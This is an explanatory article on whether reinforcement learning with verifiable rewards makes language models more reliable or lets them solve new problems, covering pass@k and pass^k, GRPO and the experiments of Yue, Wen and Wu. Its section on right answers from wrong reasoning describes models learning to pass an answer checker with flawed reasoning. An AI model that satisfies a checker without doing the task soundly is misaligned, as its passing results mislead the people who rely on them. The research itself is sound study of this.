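# Does reinforcement learning mainly make language models reliable at tasks they can already sometimes do?

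## What do single-attempt and many-attempt success measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and then strengthening whatever behavior earned a reward. Developers first used it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, mainly to bring their answers closer to what people prefer. Since about 2024 they have also applied it on a large scale to tasks where a second program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. This training makes models much better at such tasks, but researchers disagree about what kind of improvement it is. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that models without this training catch up with and then overtake the trained ones when both get many tries at each problem. This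 suggests that the training mostly makes models reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how one counts a success.

### The success rate of a model on a task

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers, one right and one wrong. Researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt.

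For any task, the model has a success rate p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples from Codex, an early code-writing model by OpenAI. Codex's success rate was 0.9 for writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and 0.005 for one that unscrambles a string after another function has rotated its letters in groups of three.

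Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p depends on the task, the model and the grader together, since the same task may be easy for another model. p is fixed, though usually unknown, so another attempt can have a different outcome without changing p. Sampling settings also matter, including temperature, which controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely ones. In one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts.

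### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that this objective weights every token equally, whatever its quality. A flawed proof in the training text shapes the model as much as a correct proof of the same length.

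The *base model* is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. It has usually had only pretraining. Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models for mathematics, but for code and for problems with images they used models that developers had already tuned on sample instructions and answers, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model tends to be unstable on those tasks.

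A *checker* is a program that marks a response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs unit tests, which try the code on inputs with known outputs. HumanEval, the test set that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. For formal proofs, the checker is a proof assistant such as Lean. Matching the final answer is the least strict of these checks, because a response with faulty reasoning can still reach the right number and get a 1. "Success" in this literature means that the checker accepted the response, and sometimes an accepted response is still flawed.

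In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*RLVR*), the model samples responses to a prompt, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and an update to the model's parameters makes the responses marked 1 more probable and those marked 0 less probable. The updated model then samples again. The training objective is to maximise the expected reward, averaged over the training prompts. Since the reward is always 1 or 0, its expected value on a prompt is p, so the basic objective is to maximise the average single-attempt success rate on the training tasks, not the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

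### Three ways to count

*Pass@1* is the average of p over a set of tasks, and it is the figure most people mean by a benchmark score. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. For a single task with independent attempts, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. For a single task, the probability of this is p^k. A benchmark's score is the mean of pass@k or pass^k over its tasks. At k = 1, both equal pass@1.

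Applied to the three Codex tasks, the formulas give very different pictures:

| p | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 39.4% | about 0 |
| 0.17 | 84.5% | about 100% | about 0 |
| 0.9 | about 100% | about 100% | 34.9% |

When k is large, pass@k separates hard tasks from very hard ones but hardly distinguishes a task with a single-attempt success rate of 0.17 from one with a rate of 0.9. Pass^k separates easy tasks from very easy ones, but it is close to zero for all hard tasks.

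Chen and colleagues took pass@k from a 2019 paper on turning pseudocode into programs and made it the standard score for Codex, a code-generation model. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) added pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service agents (models that work through a task in many steps with software tools). They added it because a business that handles millions of requests needs the same request to succeed every time.

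A model's *coverage* is the range of tasks on which it has a usable chance of success within a stated number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, which is the same measure as pass@k. Coverage is much less useful to a user who cannot tell which sample is correct. On competition mathematics, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing the final answer by majority vote or with a second model as judge raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Where a checker is available, as with unit tests, extra attempts produce a real gain. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 15.9% to 56% when it had 250 attempts at each.

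### Estimating pass@k from samples

Researchers can't know p exactly, so they estimate it by drawing n samples per task and counting the correct ones, c. Substituting c/n for p in the formula underestimates pass@k on average. For example, if p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With two samples, the estimate is 0 if both fail (a 25% chance), 0.75 if one succeeds (50%) and 1 if both succeed (25%), so it averages 0.625. Chen and colleagues found that some of this underestimation remains even when n is more than five times k. The same substitution overestimates pass^k on average.

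Their remedy, now standard, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k samples, out of the n, that contain only failures. In the example it yields 0, 1 and 1 for zero, one and two successes, which averages to 0.75, as it should. Yao and colleagues use the matching estimator for pass^k, C(c, k) / C(n, k).

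Estimating success over k attempts this way requires at least k samples per problem (n ≥ k). Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each problem and went no further than k = 100. Drawing that many is expensive when one attempt takes an agent an hour, so Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a smooth distribution of success rates to all the tasks at once and extrapolate from it. With five trials on each of 3,600 graduate-level questions, their estimates for 60 attempts were off by 1.42 percentage points on average, compared with 13.65 for the naive formula. But on a competition set of only 30 problems, the uncertainty intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

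### What an average hides

In an imaginary benchmark A, the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. In a second one, B, it has a probability p = 0.5 of solving each task on any attempt.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Benchmark B | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both models have the same pass@1, but the model on A lacks an ability that more attempts won't supply, while the model on B is able to solve every task but can't do so reliably.

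Suppose that training raises pass@1 from 50% to 75% on both A and B. On A, the gain must come from tasks that the model never solved before, so pass@10 also rises to 75%. On B, the gain can come from p rising to 0.75 on every task, and pass@10 then stays just short of 100%. So a researcher can't tell from pass@1 alone which of these happened.

Real benchmarks fall somewhere between A and B. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to live software products, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.79% of attempts on average. It solved 87.62% of tasks at least once in three tries and 58.82% all three times. If every task had the same p, those last two figures would be about 98% and 40%, so the model must solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

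### Nines

Engineers count reliability in *nines*. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A missing nine matters when a task is repeated. The table gives p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

| p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

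A model that succeeds at a task 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing it a hundred times without a failure. To have a 99% chance of doing so, it would need a success rate of about 99.99% on each attempt.

High reliability also takes many attempts to measure. A model whose true success rate on a task is exactly 99.9% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without failing, so it takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is above 99.9%. Benchmarks that run each task three or five times make far too few attempts to show this for a single task.

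### Moving p up, or lifting it off zero

In terms of these measures, the dispute over RLVR is about how training changes p. One possibility is *sharpening*, in which training shifts probability towards correct responses that the base model already produces, raising p from, say, 0.1 to 0.99. This is a large improvement for a user: pass@1 rises from 10% to 99%, and the chance of ten successes in a row rises from almost zero to 90%. But pass@100 barely changes, because it was already 99.997%.

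The other possibility is *widening*, where the trained model solves tasks that the base model did not solve in the same number of attempts. Suppose p rises from one in a million to 0.1. Pass@100 then increases from 0.01% to 99.997%, but the model is still unreliable because it fails nine out of ten attempts. A single training run can do both on different tasks, and can also lower p on others.

The phrase "lift p off zero" is rarely literally true, because p is hardly ever exactly zero. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, would solve every problem with unlimited samples. Yue and colleagues accept this for an astronomically large k, but respond that their base models found correct solutions at k of 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers of samples for a laboratory.

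A measured success rate of zero means only that no success appeared in k attempts. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000 samples each. Eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the same problems even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the smaller share of code in Pythia's training data. The Pythia models' true success rates may be 1 in 100,000 or far less, and the experiment cannot distinguish these. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that n samples cannot resolve success rates between zero and 1/n. For example, a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all of 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time.

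The chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that the share of a benchmark's problems solved at least once can approach 100% far more slowly, because a small fraction of problems have such low success rates that they stay unsolved through thousands of attempts. A claim that training made an unsolvable task solvable therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the base model had.

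## What did the pass@k experiments find, and do they hold up?

Yue and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The base models caught up with the versions trained by reinforcement learning after tens or hundreds of attempts, and in most comparisons they then overtook them. The paper on DeepSeekMath, an earlier mathematics model, had reported this pattern in one model on two benchmarks. Yue and colleagues looked for it in several model families, on mathematics, code and problems with images.

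### The models and the tests

Most of the trained mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against the other responses to the same problem. The project trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models that had performed strongly on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition.

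For code, they tested CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems, and the larger DeepCoder-14B. Both were tested on LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from recent programming contests. For images, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams. They left multiple-choice questions out of its tests because a model can get those right by chance.

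The models answered at temperature 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, or about twice that for DeepCoder-14B and its starting model. Researchers usually put a few worked examples in a base model's prompt to keep its output coherent and well formatted. The experiments omitted these examples so that both models in a pair saw the same prompt, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text. Any resulting bias would be against the base models.

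On Minerva, a set of technical problems, many of them in physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was still about 9 points ahead of its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, models trained with the stronger recipes started nearly 30 points ahead of the base model, but that lead disappeared as the number of attempts, k, grew.

Yue and colleagues also ran the training themselves, so they could track how both measures changed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 held-out problems and on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

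| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out Omni-MATH: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 150 the model was about two and a half times as likely to solve a held-out problem in one attempt, and pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems out of 821. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and held-out pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. So most of the held-out gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when the model was mainly getting better at the training problems.

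### Narrowed or unchanged?

The paper's comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B, gives a milder result than the usual summary of the paper, which is that RLVR narrows coverage.

| Algorithm | Held-out Omni-MATH: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
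| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

On MATH500, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at pass@256, by one to six problems. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, three were slightly ahead and three were slightly behind. The GRPO figures come from step 150 of the run above, before most of its drop in coverage.

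MATH500 also leaves little room for improvement, because the base model solves all but 19 of its 500 problems within 256 attempts. Pass@256 can therefore rise by at most 3.8 points, although it could fall by 96. A benchmark like this can show a model's range of solvable problems narrowing much more easily than widening.

Differences of a point or so may be noise. For each problem, Yue and colleagues drew as many samples as the largest k on the curve, so at that k the standard estimator counts the problems with at least one correct answer in a single batch. A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average will count as unsolved in about 37% of batches of 256. If a benchmark has several problems like this, the same model's score can change by a few problems from one batch to the next.

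Coverage is therefore more fairly described as unchanged for the six algorithms, though it did narrow in the GRPO run at step 450, which had a net loss of about 43 of the 821 held-out problems. How much coverage a model loses seems to depend on the length and settings of the training. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the base model, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, although one might expect such a penalty to protect coverage. Sampling 32 responses to each training problem instead of 8 raised pass@128, but the base model still scored higher. That run stopped after 220 steps for lack of computing power.

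In the same table, the base model solves 69.1% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts, while the best of the six trained models solves 28.1% in one attempt. Yue and colleagues call this difference the sampling efficiency gap, and in the table the gap ranges from 41 to 45 points depending on the algorithm. If sharpening alone could make a model reliably solve every problem that the base model solves within 256 attempts, pass@1 would more than double again.

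### Does the trained model solve anything new?

Pass@k can fall even if a model learns to solve some new problems while forgetting others, so Yue and colleagues looked at individual problems. For each Minerva problem, they computed the share of attempts that succeeded before and after training. After training, more problems had a share close to 1 and fewer had a low share such as 0.1 or 0.2, as expected from sharpening. But more problems also had a share of exactly 0. Training made the model more reliable on most of the problems it had sometimes solved, but left it unable to solve others.

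On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23, and CodeR1-Zero solved 19 of those and one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was on average as unsure as with a coin toss. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was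 already in the base model's distribution.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, both because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity is an average over all tokens. If the base model gives one step in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, but the base model would almost never produce that step.

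Training also makes a model's output less varied, which might be the only reason the trained model falls behind. To check this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, another American competition, a temperature of 0.9 raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model did slightly better than at its usual temperature but still trailed the base model, so lower entropy explains at most part of the narrowing.

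Raising the temperature to match token entropy may not have restored the variety of answers, though, which is what matters for pass@k. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of both tokens and final answers for DAPO-32B and its base model, using 32 responses per question. Training raised the average entropy per token from 0.18 to 0.29 but lowered the entropy of the final answers from 1.61 to 0.61, so the trained model varied its wording more and its answers less.

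### Imitation widened coverage

Training by imitation had a different effect in the same setting. Yue and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, the RLVR-trained Oat-Zero, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model, which learned from long solutions that the base model would probably never have written, had a pass@k curve well above the base model's at every k. This shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn abilities that RLVR did not give it. It doesn't show where the teacher's ability came from, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning.

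Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions, or reinforcement learning using the DAPO recipe. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learned model solved 40.8% of problems in a single attempt, against 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learned model 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning never lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four and raised it on the two AIME sets.

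### Counting gains and losses question by question

Wu and colleagues mostly ran a larger version of the check on solved problems. They compared models before and after RLVR on the same questions, with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question for most of the mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects, including code, science and factual questions. They then sorted the questions by which models solved them at least once: both, only the trained model, only the earlier model, or neither.

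| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
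| Open Vision Reasoner-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Some of this turnover would happen without any training. If researchers sampled the same model twice, a few questions with very low success rates would count as solved in one batch and not in the other, and the gains and losses would be about equal. In the table, the losses are larger than the gains in every row, although the rows aren't independent, since several share a starting model and most share benchmarks.

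The loss varies a lot. The second version of ProRL solves a net 127 fewer questions than its starting model, a drop of about 5%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has a net loss of 7 questions out of nearly 2,500, or 0.3%, which is hard to call narrowing. All of these comparisons use very large k. With only one attempt per question, the trained models usually did far better.

ProRL's developers reported that their long reinforcement learning run widened coverage, but its results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, depend on k. On the dice puzzles, the starting model solved none on the first attempt and 54% within 2,048 attempts, and it needed 8,192 attempts to solve them all. ProRL solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32. If the test stopped at 1,000 attempts, training would appear to have made half of these puzzles solvable, when the results at 8,192 suggest it only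 made the model more likely to solve them on each attempt.

ProRL was still ahead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, it led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt, but the starting model had overtaken it by 1,024 attempts, 40% to 30%.

Answer formatting complicates these puzzle results. The starting model often gave answers that the checker couldn't read, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, so Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and wrote extra rules to extract its answers. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym and generally used the expected format. Without the extra rules, a model that had only learned how to write down its answer would seem to have learned to solve the puzzle.

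They also followed a DAPO run on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, with results similar to those of the GRPO run on Omni-MATH. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, mostly in the second half of the run. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage temporarily rose above its starting level but finished below it.

Sharpening alone need not cause any of this loss. Wu and colleagues prove that if an update multiplied the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, and took the added probability from incorrect responses, pass@k could not fall at any k. A real update is based on only a few sampled responses and changes parameters shared by all questions, so it can lower the success rate on one question while raising it on another.

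### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to these experiments is that checking only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. This matters most on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guesses in that range would match the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems, or about 19 out of 30. A pass@1024 score on AIME is therefore poor evidence of reasoning by itself, though the 64% figure doesn't estimate how often luck helped language models, since they don't guess at random and often repeat the same wrong answer.

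The base model is also more likely to reach the right answer by luck in at least one attempt, because RLVR reduces the variety of answers a model gives.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their criticism on this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. It judged each solution several times, and the researchers plotted the results under a lenient rule (at least one verdict of "correct"), a strict rule (all verdicts "correct") and a majority rule. They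 inspected the difficult cases by hand.

In the earlier version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) printed some answers that ordinary pass@k would credit despite faulty reasoning. In one problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals meet at the origin. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, assumed the rhombus was a square and placed the intersection of the diagonals elsewhere, but still got the correct answer, 480. Another problem asks for the number of rectangles inside a regular twelve-sided polygon. The model left out some diagonals, counted pairs of lines that form no rectangle, got 630, and halved it to reach the correct answer.

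With ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, overtakes its trained version, DAPO-32B, as k grows. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model was clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised them. The gap was smaller on MATH500 and AMC 2023 because the base model could solve most of those problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts. Training didn't improve results on Minerva, probably because DAPO-32B had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

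If the judge is right, this is widening on AIME, since within the same number of attempts the trained model finds sound solutions to problems for which the base model finds only lucky answers. But the judge may be too strict. Wen and colleagues instructed it to treat missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it may reject correct but terse solutions. More of those would come from the base model, which averages 1,247 tokens per response on AIME 2024, compared with 6,908 for DAPO-32B, according to Wu and colleagues. The repeated verdicts all come from one small model, so its mistakes probably repeat too. The gap at 1,024 attempts is harder to attribute to a judge that is too lenient, because if it wrongly accepted some solutions, the base model would catch up as k grew, as it does with lucky answers.

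The critics also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. GRPO strengthens responses that earn more than the average for their problem. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to a problem use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 5% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sound responses earn 0.9 on average, far above the overall average of 0.135, while flawed ones earn 0.05, a little below it. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, and it does so whenever sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues accept that this condition can fail, for instance when a bias from pretraining leads to the right answer by a wrong route, and training would then strengthen the bias.

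The effect appeared in their own DAPO run, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly on nearly every attempt, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of those correct answers. A model can therefore learn to pass the checker consistently before it can reliably solve the problems with sound reasoning.

### Checks by hand and the evidence from code

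Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck should matter most. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among the hardest of those, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6.

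These checks show that the base model's rare successes weren't all luck. But they cover very few problems and require only one sound solution for each, so we don't know how many of the other correct answers were accidents. The critics also used a different trained model, from a much stronger recipe than SimpleRL-Zoo's, and it may have learned more. Both results could hold if weaker training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, while stronger training also helps it solve new ones in hard, unfamiliar mathematics. Neither set of experiments tests this directly.

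Lucky answers also affect the sampling efficiency gap. The base model solves 69.1% of Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts, but it probably gets some of them right by luck. Training can't make the model reliable on those problems without teaching it to solve them, so the ceiling for sharpening is lower than 69.1%, by an unknown amount.

Code is a better test, since a program that passes all its unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern as in mathematics, with the base model ahead at large k. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was clearly ahead of its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1 also kept a lead on the newest version, and at large k its whole lead came from medium and hard problems.

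The two models also appear in Wu and colleagues, where the starting model is the same and the budget is 2,048 attempts.

| Model | LiveCodeBench v5, pass@2048 | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 62.2% | 62.6% |

At 2,048 attempts, AceReason no longer leads its starting model. On version 6, it gained one problem and lost two relative to that model. The starting model may have still been catching up at 1,024 attempts and caught up by 2,048, or the two groups may have sampled or tested the models differently. The published figures fit either explanation.

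AceReason's developers reported four AIME 2024 math problems that it solved and its starting model did not, with 64 attempts each. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They published solutions whose reasoning they considered correct.

On code, these trained models have a large lead at one attempt, a lead still visible at several hundred attempts in some experiments, and none at 2,048. Whether that counts as widening the range of problems the models can solve depends on how many attempts one allows.

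The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve is good for small models and long training runs, but weak for the larger models, where gains and losses nearly cancel. The stronger claim, that the base model could already do everything the trained model can, rests partly on AIME scores that luck can inflate and on a perplexity test that can miss a rare step. Yue and colleagues are more cautious than many people who cite them. On their project page, they say they don't claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, and they don't rule out that larger models and more training data would change the result. None of the models in these comparisons has more than 32 billion parameters.

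## How does reinforcement learning raise a success rate, and where does it slow?

How fast training raises the success rate p on a task depends mostly on p itself. It rises quickly when the model solves the task about half the time and very slowly when the model almost never or almost always solves it, because the algorithm learns by comparing right responses with wrong ones, and at those extremes nearly all the samples are right or nearly all are wrong.

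### One step of GRPO

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same task, which saves a lot of computing. One step on one task goes like this:

1. The model samples a group of G responses, usually 8 or 16.
2. The checker marks each response 1 or 0.
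3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean mark from each mark.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
5. The optimiser changes the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Most versions also clip the update, which limits how much one step can change the probability of any token. Some add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

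Suppose two of eight responses are right. The mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, each right response gets only 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every mark equals the mean, so the group has no effect on the model.

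Bay and Yearick (2026) proved an exact formula for the size of this update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k right responses out of G, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that makes the right responses more probable and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more probable. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the marks. For a group of eight, it is 0.50 when four responses are right, 0.33 when one is right, and 0 when all or none are right. The formula ignores clipping and the drift penalty.

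### A toy model with one task

The slowdown at both ends follows from a simple calculation. Imagine a model with one task and one adjustable number, a score s, that sets its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a success rate of 50%, 4.6 gives 99%, and −4.6 gives 1%. A small increase in s raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. Training by exact gradient ascent on p therefore changes s at a rate of p(1 − p), if we set the learning rate to 1. To get the speed at which p changes, we multiply the two:

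dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) is the variance of the marks, which measures how mixed the attempts are between success and failure. The other measures how much a change in the score moves the success rate, p. Both shrink towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Success rate | Speed of learning, compared with 50% | Groups of 16 with identical marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/62,600 | 98.4%, all wrong |
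| 1% | 1/640 | 85.1%, all wrong |
| 10% | 1/7.7 | 18.5%, all wrong |
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 1/7.7 | 18.5%, all right |
| 99% | 1/640 | 85.1%, all right |
| 99.9% | 1/62,600 | 98.4%, all right |

The two right-hand columns show the same slowness, so their effects don't multiply. The average update is small at p = 0.1% largely because 98 out of 100 groups contribute nothing to it.

All-wrong groups quickly become rarer as the success rate rises from a low level. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that the share of all-wrong groups of 16 falls from 18.5% at a success rate of 0.1 to 2.8% at 0.2 and 0.33% at 0.3. A task's success rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. Early progress is also noisy, because the update from a group with one success depends on a single example of what to do. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows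 that the signal is weakest relative to the noise in this case.

### How many groups teach nothing in practice

In real training sets, the model's success rate on a large share of the tasks is close to 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's recorded success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of 8 attempts, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong and produce no update. The figure is 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems silent at every group size, because the model solved them in either none or all of the 64 attempts. But 64 failures in a row don't prove a success rate of zero, so some of these problems would produce an update in a large enough group.

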